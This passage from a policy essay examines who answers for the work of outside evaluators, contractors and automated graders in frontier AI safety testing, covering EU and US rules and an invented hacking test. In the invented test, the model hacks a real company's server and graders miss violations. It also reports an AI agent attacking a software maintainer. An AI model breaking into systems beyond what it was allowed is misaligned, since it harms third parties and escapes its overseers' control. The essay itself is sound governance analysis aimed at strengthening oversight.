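Outside evaluators control the publication of their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models and publish what they find, if the evaluators follow certain rules. This promise is close to the safe harbour that California's working group wanted. A sentence like the one in the Opus 5.5 summary would not be enough for the AI Office, but the public may never see the fuller account.

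The chapter also requires each signatory to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A board-level committee or similar body must oversee the risk, and particular executives must be responsible for managing it. Someone who does not also run the core business must handle monitoring, and another person, such as the head of internal audit, must provide assurance that the system works. The regulator can use these assignments to identify which managers to question, but the rules don't cover people outside the company.

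Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum. The fines cover negligent as well as intentional breaches, including incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, and the company pays even if an outside evaluator made the mistake.

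The US federal government has relied on a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misdescribed its auditor would face no penalty under it.

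| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | What the report must cover about outsiders | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers, to the public | The extent of evaluators' involvement | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, to the public | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, to the public | The same, plus a published audit report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
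| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | Evaluators' reports, the reasons for choosing them, and their access | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The three state laws do not mention automated evaluators. A developer's own AI model is not a third party, so a developer could have it grade every transcript and leave this out of its transparency report. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had judged Opus 4.8, but the laws did not require this. The laws would apply only if a disclosure was misleading, for example if a developer wrote that experts had graded answers that a model had graded. The EU Code's criteria for a qualified evaluation team are about people, and it has no separate standard for AI graders. California could still cover automated grading under SB 813 when it decides which methods are credible.

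### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Under the state laws, a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined, so one whose framework guaranteed that outside evaluators could publish unfavourable findings would risk a penalty if it blocked publication. Evaluators' freedom to publish now depends mostly on private contracts, some of which have let the developer veto publication.

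Few frameworks are precise enough to enforce in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

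Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was unclear who had the final say.

The SaferAI researchers scored documents, and they accept that scoring involves judgement. A company may also do more than it writes down. But an attorney general enforcing a framework also has to start with its wording. A company that promises a named evaluator three weeks of access could be fined for giving two, while a promise to "consider" outside testing is hard to break. The laws therefore give developers a reason to stay vague. SB 53 does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because a large developer must publish its reasons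 within 30 days of any material change. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

### Grading the audits

Even a law that required every developer to hire an auditor would leave readers unsure how much the auditor had been able to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear:

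- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
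- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The proposal draws on current AI testing and on auditing in other industries. It is still unclear whether two auditors would give the same job the same level. Not all of the proposal's 48 authors endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if developers adopted it. They also know what access developers usually refuse, which is a reason to take the proposal seriously.

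The levels would make the phrase "external testing" more informative. Readers who saw "AAL-1" beside it would know that the outside evaluators had relied largely on information from the developer, but not who the evaluators were or which steps they had carried out.

Brundage and colleagues also want rules for auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and accreditation that a body modelled on the PCAOB could revoke. This would go further than the Illinois law, which doesn't fine auditors for signing false reports. An audit's conclusions would also lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, so a report that relied on a sealed test environment would no longer be valid once someone found an open connection.

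The proposal allows auditors to subcontract work when they lack expertise, and recommends automating audit procedures wherever feasible. Both make sense for small firms with a few weeks to examine a large company, but they bring the problem of unclear attribution into the audit itself. An auditor that used its own automated grader to certify a developer's automated graders would need to disclose that too.

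## Who should answer for each participant's work

Auditors, drug companies and medical journals follow different rules about who answers for shared work. Applying those rules to a single AI safety test makes the differences easier to see. The test below and its numbers are invented.

A developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. A contractor builds a simulated company network. Four security testers from a staffing firm write 60 challenges, each with an answer key containing the hidden text that a successful attacker would find. The model attempts each challenge 10 times, for 600 runs in total. The developer's previous model grades the runs automatically, comparing each answer with the key and looking for violations, meaning attacks on off-limits machines. Two employees read some of the transcripts. A non-profit evaluator then reviews the work and repeats the five hardest challenges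 with a larger token budget.

| Step | Who did it | Who checked it | How much they checked | Who answers to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Developer's security team | Non-profit | All of it | Developer's head of security |
| Challenges and answer keys | Four testers from the staffing firm | A fifth tester from the same firm | 15 of 60 | Developer's head of evaluations |
| Environment | Contractor | Nobody | None | Head of evaluations |
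| Prompt and runs | Developer's evaluation team | Nobody | None | Head of evaluations |
| Grading | Developer's previous model, set up by the evaluation team | Two employees | All 8 flagged runs and 60 of the other 592 | Head of evaluations |
| Transcript review | The same two employees | Non-profit | 20 of the 68 transcripts they read | Head of evaluations |
| Outside review | Non-profit | Developer, for factual errors only | The whole review | Non-profit |
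| Interpretation and final text | Evaluation team | Non-profit | An early draft | Head of evaluations |
| Release decision | Chief executive | Board committee | A four-page summary | Chief executive |

The table would be useful even before anything went wrong, because filling it in would show the developer that nobody had checked the environment or the prompt describing it.

### Four faults under four rules

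Suppose the test has four faults.

Six answer keys are wrong because the testers changed the challenges after writing the keys. The grader marks correct solutions to those challenges as failures, so the model cannot score above 90% and looks less dangerous than it is. The fifth tester chose 15 challenges at random to check, which left about a one-in-six chance of missing all six errors.

The grader also misses violations. The model committed violations in 20 runs and the grader flagged eight, so the report gives a rate of 1.3% when the true rate is 3.3%. The employees read 60 unflagged transcripts, but none contained the 12 violations the grader missed. The chance of that was about one in four.

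The contractor left the network connected to the internet, although the developer's prompt told the model that it was offline. In one run, the model broke into a real company's server.

The non-profit also found that the model could solve two of the five hardest challenges with the larger budget, after solving none of them in the developer's runs. The developer's report leaves this out and mentions only that an outside review "broadly supported" its conclusions.

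The four rules assign these faults differently. Under sole responsibility, the default in auditing, the developer answers for everything. Under divided responsibility, which US auditors may choose, the developer's report names the staffing firm as responsible for the answer keys and the contractor as responsible for the environment. Under written transfer, as in US drug trials, the developer keeps any duty that its contracts omit. If the staffing firm's contract requires correct keys and the contractor's contract doesn't mention internet access, the staffing firm answers for the keys and the developer answers for the internet access. Under the guarantor rule, from medical journals, each contributor answers for their own part and one named person answers for the whole.

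| Fault | Signer answers for all | Divided and stated | Transferred in writing | Contributors and a guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Developer | Staffing firm | Staffing firm | The testers for the keys, the guarantor for the report |
| Missed violations | Developer | Developer | Developer | Whoever set up the grader, and the guarantor |
| Open connection | Developer | Contractor, except for the prompt | Developer | The contractor for the network, the prompt's writer for the prompt, the guarantor for the mismatch |
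| Left-out result | Developer | Developer | Developer | Guarantor |

All four rules hold the developer or its staff responsible for the missed violations and the omitted result. An automated grader cannot sign a contract or accept a share of responsibility, and the developer wrote the final text. The rules differ only on who answers for steps that an outside firm carried out.

The disagreement would matter to the company whose server the model broke into. Under divided responsibility, the company would have to pursue the contractor for the open connection. Under written transfer, it would pursue the developer, unless one more line in a contract it had never seen made the contractor responsible.

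### Control, checking, repair and incentives

For businesses that use AI under regulation, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping one party primarily responsible. Similar considerations help in choosing between the four rules.

The best argument for dividing responsibility is that different participants controlled different steps. The contractor's engineers configured the network, and only the testers knew that they had changed six challenges, so it seems harsh to blame the developer for details it never saw. But the developer chose both firms, set their deadlines and decided that checking 15 challenges was enough. It also wrote the prompt, so it would be unfair to hold the contractor responsible for the prompt's false statement that the model was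 offline.

The ability to check a step is a clearer reason to hold the developer accountable. Lawyers and economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That principle doesn't settle who should answer for the open connection, because either company could have tested it in seconds. Assigning the test to one of them beforehand would have helped more. Answer keys are harder to check, since a developer without the right expertise can't judge a key by reading it. The developer could still have paid the fifth tester to solve all 60 challenges, at about four times the cost. A developer that decides to save this money should answer for the risk.

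The best argument for making the signer responsible for everything is that it makes repair easier. The testers can correct their keys, but only the developer can amend its report. The hacked company needs someone to explain what the model took, delete any copies and pay for the damage. The developer has the transcripts and probably the money, while the contractor has the network logs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where each participant can plausibly blame another and it is hard to find who can fix the problem. The hacked company should be able to bring its whole claim to the developer, which can then recover some of the cost from the contractor.

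Readers who suspect an error also need to know whom to contact. *EvalCards (2025)*, a proposal separate from the Evaluation Cards software, recommends that reports link to a form for challenging their claims, identify the team that must respond, and set deadlines for the team's decisions.

Making the developer solely responsible gives it a reason to check everyone's work, but a contractor that faces no consequences for its mistakes may become careless. A contract requiring the contractor to reimburse the developer would mostly solve this. Dividing responsibility creates a worse problem. Unlike a US auditor, a developer has no duty to vet the firms it hires, so it could choose the cheapest one and name it in the report as the one to blame. Heavy liability could also drive away small non-profits, which could not afford to compensate a hacked company.

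None of the rules does much about the left-out result. The developer would answer for the omission, but if the non-profit could not publish, only the developer could reveal it. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) makes the same point about the summer's hacking incidents, which the public learned about because the companies chose to disclose them. The paper advocates licensed outside verifiers, but the point does not depend on licensing. The non-profit's right to publish its finding therefore matters more than the choice of rule.

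Even with that right, a reviewer may hesitate to use it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently? (2026)* cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that people who test them risk losing access or facing legal threats. A reviewer who hopes to return next year therefore has a reason to accept the phrase "broadly supported". Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but add that it should not create a "liability gap" that leaves a victim with nobody to claim from.

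On balance, the developer should answer to readers and victims for every step except the outside review, and contracts should settle who reimburses whom. The non-profit that did the review should answer for its findings in its own words, because a developer that answered for them would have an incentive to edit them.

### Who answers inside the developer

If only "the developer" answers for the work, everyone who works there may assume that someone else is responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses this as the "problem of many hands", in which it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for what an organisation does because many people contribute to it. Punishing individuals may be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

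The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people whose actions combined to cause an outcome is responsible for it, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The open connection involves both, because an engineer at the contractor answers for the connection and an employee of the developer answers for the prompt, but neither had the job of comparing the two.

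Thompson thinks we accept excuses too easily. An executive who pleads ignorance is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee the particular one. Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone.

Thompson's main proposal is to appoint people in advance to oversee how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. He admits that this involves more people, but their duties are more precise. In the invented test, the head of evaluations would have to make sure that someone compared the prompt with the network before each run. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people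 who know an organisation best usually depend on it. Evaluators who work inside a developer for a few months face the same difficulty.

Critics could object that it is unfair to blame a guarantor for a mistake that a stranger made at another company. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that institutions can assign responsibility to individuals if they do so fairly. For a guarantor, fairness should mean at least that the person accepted the role beforehand and could stop the test. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* notes that it is hard to work out who is in command when the key people don't all belong to one organisation. The head of evaluations cannot give orders to the contractor's engineers, but can refuse to start the runs until they show that the connection is closed.

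Thompson also criticises inquiries that decline to assign individual blame, such as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. He considers an analysis without individual responsibility an inadequate guide for decision makers. A company can assign individual responsibility and still hold the blameless postmortems that engineers use. It can promise not to punish engineers who describe their mistakes honestly, and also name, before the test, the officer who answers for the result.

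Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some combinations of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. Their framework, which draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, lists 20 conditions for unaccountability, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the incident they examined, an agent attacked a software maintainer, and the agent's operator could not be identified.

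By contrast, *Diffused responsibility*, which is about AI that advises doctors, attributes responsibility gaps to poor management of shared responsibility. I think this view fits AI safety reports better. A safety report has a signer, and a contract normally connects the signer to each outside firm it pays, whereas nobody had signed for the OpenClaw agent's work.

### Blame and the nearest human

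Naming individuals can also direct blame at the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Many headlines blamed human error, although the plant's design had misled the operators and its managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters.

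In the invented test, the people closest to the automated grader are the two employees who read 68 transcripts. If the missed violations became public, the developer could truthfully say that "human reviewers" had failed to catch them. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes (2019)* calculates a person's responsibility from how much they add to what the machine would have done without them. When a procedure requires an operator to follow the machine's indications, the operator adds nothing and has zero causal responsibility. The same would be true of an employee who could only confirm the grader's flags. The two reviewers did add something by reading 60 unflagged transcripts, but they couldn't find violations outside their sample. Whoever set the sample size should answer for the violations missed there.

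Contractors can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)* warns that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability onto users and contractors, and gives the example of a nurse blamed for missing a chatbot's bad medication advice. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI (2023)* notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. A freelance tester named beside a faulty answer key might be easy to blame too.

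However, the public does not always blame the nearest human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents (2018)* reports three studies in which people gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions (2026)*, Zhai and colleagues found that people assigned humans less responsibility as cars became more automated, though other researchers found that people still assigned some to the occupants of fully automated cars. These studies asked people to judge crashes, while Elish studied press coverage and official responses to real accidents, so both could be right. Blaming the machine would not help the hacked company, since a machine can't pay.

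Sometimes the person nearest the failure deserves part of the blame. A tester who changes a challenge and forgets to update the key has made an ordinary mistake within their control. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* suggests asking whether the organisation expected too much of the operator or gave them conflicting roles. To answer this later, investigators need records made at the time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints (2026)* recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. For the two reviewers, the log would show which transcripts they had, how long they had to read them, and that nobody had shown them the network traffic.

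### Who answers for an automated evaluator

An automated grader cannot answer for its own verdicts, so a person or organisation has to. The candidates are the operator who set it up, the company that made it, and the person who relied on its verdict.

The operator should usually be the first to answer for an automated grader's work, because it chooses the model, the prompt, the rubric and the threshold, and can measure the grader's errors before using it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree (2026)* compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on the same 2,160 episodes from a benchmark for AI agents. None of the evaluators did better at judging whether the agent had followed the rules than a baseline that always answered "compliant". An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode again, so an operator who checked only for consistency would not have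 noticed the problem.

Overall accuracy can be just as misleading in the invented test. The grader was right about 588 of the 600 runs, or 98%, but missed 12 of the 20 violations. A program that never reported a violation would have been right 96.7% of the time.

The maker's responsibility is narrower. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* summarises Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that manufacturers are hard to hold responsible for behaviour they cannot foresee or control, which leaves a "responsibility gap". The gap is smaller for graders, because the operator can test them on transcripts people have already marked. The maker should still answer for its own claims, such as a published error rate, and for changing the model without telling the operator.

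The chief executive relied on the grader's verdict when deciding to release the model. An executive who never asked how often the grader was wrong should answer for that. But if company policy required release whenever the reported violation rate was below 2%, whoever wrote the policy should answer for it too.

In the invented test, the grader's operator, its maker and the person who relied on it all belong to the developer. This makes it easy to decide who answers for the grader, but the developer also has an interest in a lenient one. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)* calls it a conflict of interest when a model judges safety-filtered versions of itself or a close relative.

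Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured favouritism among four families of openly available models by having each family judge every pair of candidates, 9,312 judgments in all. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the support a family's answers got from its own judge with the support they got from the other judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, so someone has to answer for the choice of graders even when there are several. The models were fairly old and were judging general answers, so the size of the effect could differ in safety tests.

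A smaller study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), is closer to safety testing. Afrasyab deleted part of a patient's message and checked whether four models recognised that they lacked information. AI judges from the four models' companies then scored all the answers. Removing the judge made by a model's own company changed which model looked safest. In a sample of 50 answers, the AI judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the judges were not clearly more lenient than both clinicians.

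A developer that uses its own model as the grader should answer as both operator and maker. Such a grader may favour its maker's models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages (2026)* describes a joint test whose organisers chose a judge from a different family to avoid this bias and compared its verdicts with human ones. A developer could also use a competitor's model, but the competitor may be biased against the developer's model, so readers should still know who made the grader. When Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to test OpenAI's models, its staff also reviewed the results by hand.

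When an outside evaluator grades with the developer's model, the evaluator should answer for the verdicts, because it chose the tool. The developer should answer for whether it supplied the ordinary version of the model, something the evaluator may be unable to check.

### What disclosure costs, and how to reduce the cost

If an attribution table names the staffing firm, attackers can learn who may hold the answer keys and working attacks. The developer could name the firm only to a regulator and describe it publicly as "a security staffing firm", leaving the rest of the row unchanged. Readers would still learn that a tester from the same firm had checked 15 of the 60 challenges.

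If developers named a firm only to a regulator, readers could no longer see that several developers used the same supplier. That would have mattered in 2026, when Irregular built test environments for at least four developers. The regulator could publish how many developers each unnamed firm works for, and developers could publish the names once they had retired the test.

The testers' privacy and safety need more protection than the firm's, since criminals might threaten people who can write attacks. The public report could list each tester's qualifications under a number that stays the same in later reports. A reader could then see that Tester 3 wrote 20 challenges and that Tester 5, who checked them, worked for the developer the year before. In a small field, even qualifications might identify someone, so the developer could give ranges instead. An auditor or regulator could hold the names.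 Testers who want public credit should be able to have it.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding prices, prompts and methods than for hiding who did the work. A developer can avoid most disputes by including a clause in every contract that lets it disclose the contracted firm's role in a line of the report. Epoch AI, by contrast, said its contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. When some details have to stay secret, different readers can get different versions of the report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* proposes that developers, schools and parents each get findings about an AI tutor at an appropriate level of confidentiality, while the public gets anonymous, combined results and a statement of assurance. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a redacted report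 and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

Redaction can also hide embarrassing facts, so someone outside the company should check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude read the full version of an incident account that Anthropic had redacted, judged it important, and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Claude could not make Anthropic publish it. An outside reviewer with the right to say publicly that a redaction was misleading would be a better safeguard.

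Length is the easiest drawback to reduce. The invented table takes up about half a page, so a system card with 50 tests would need about 25 pages of tables. Developers could print full tables only for the tests that affected the release decision and put the others in an online register. They could also state once that their own staff did every step unless a table shows otherwise, if this is true of the grading as well as the runs.
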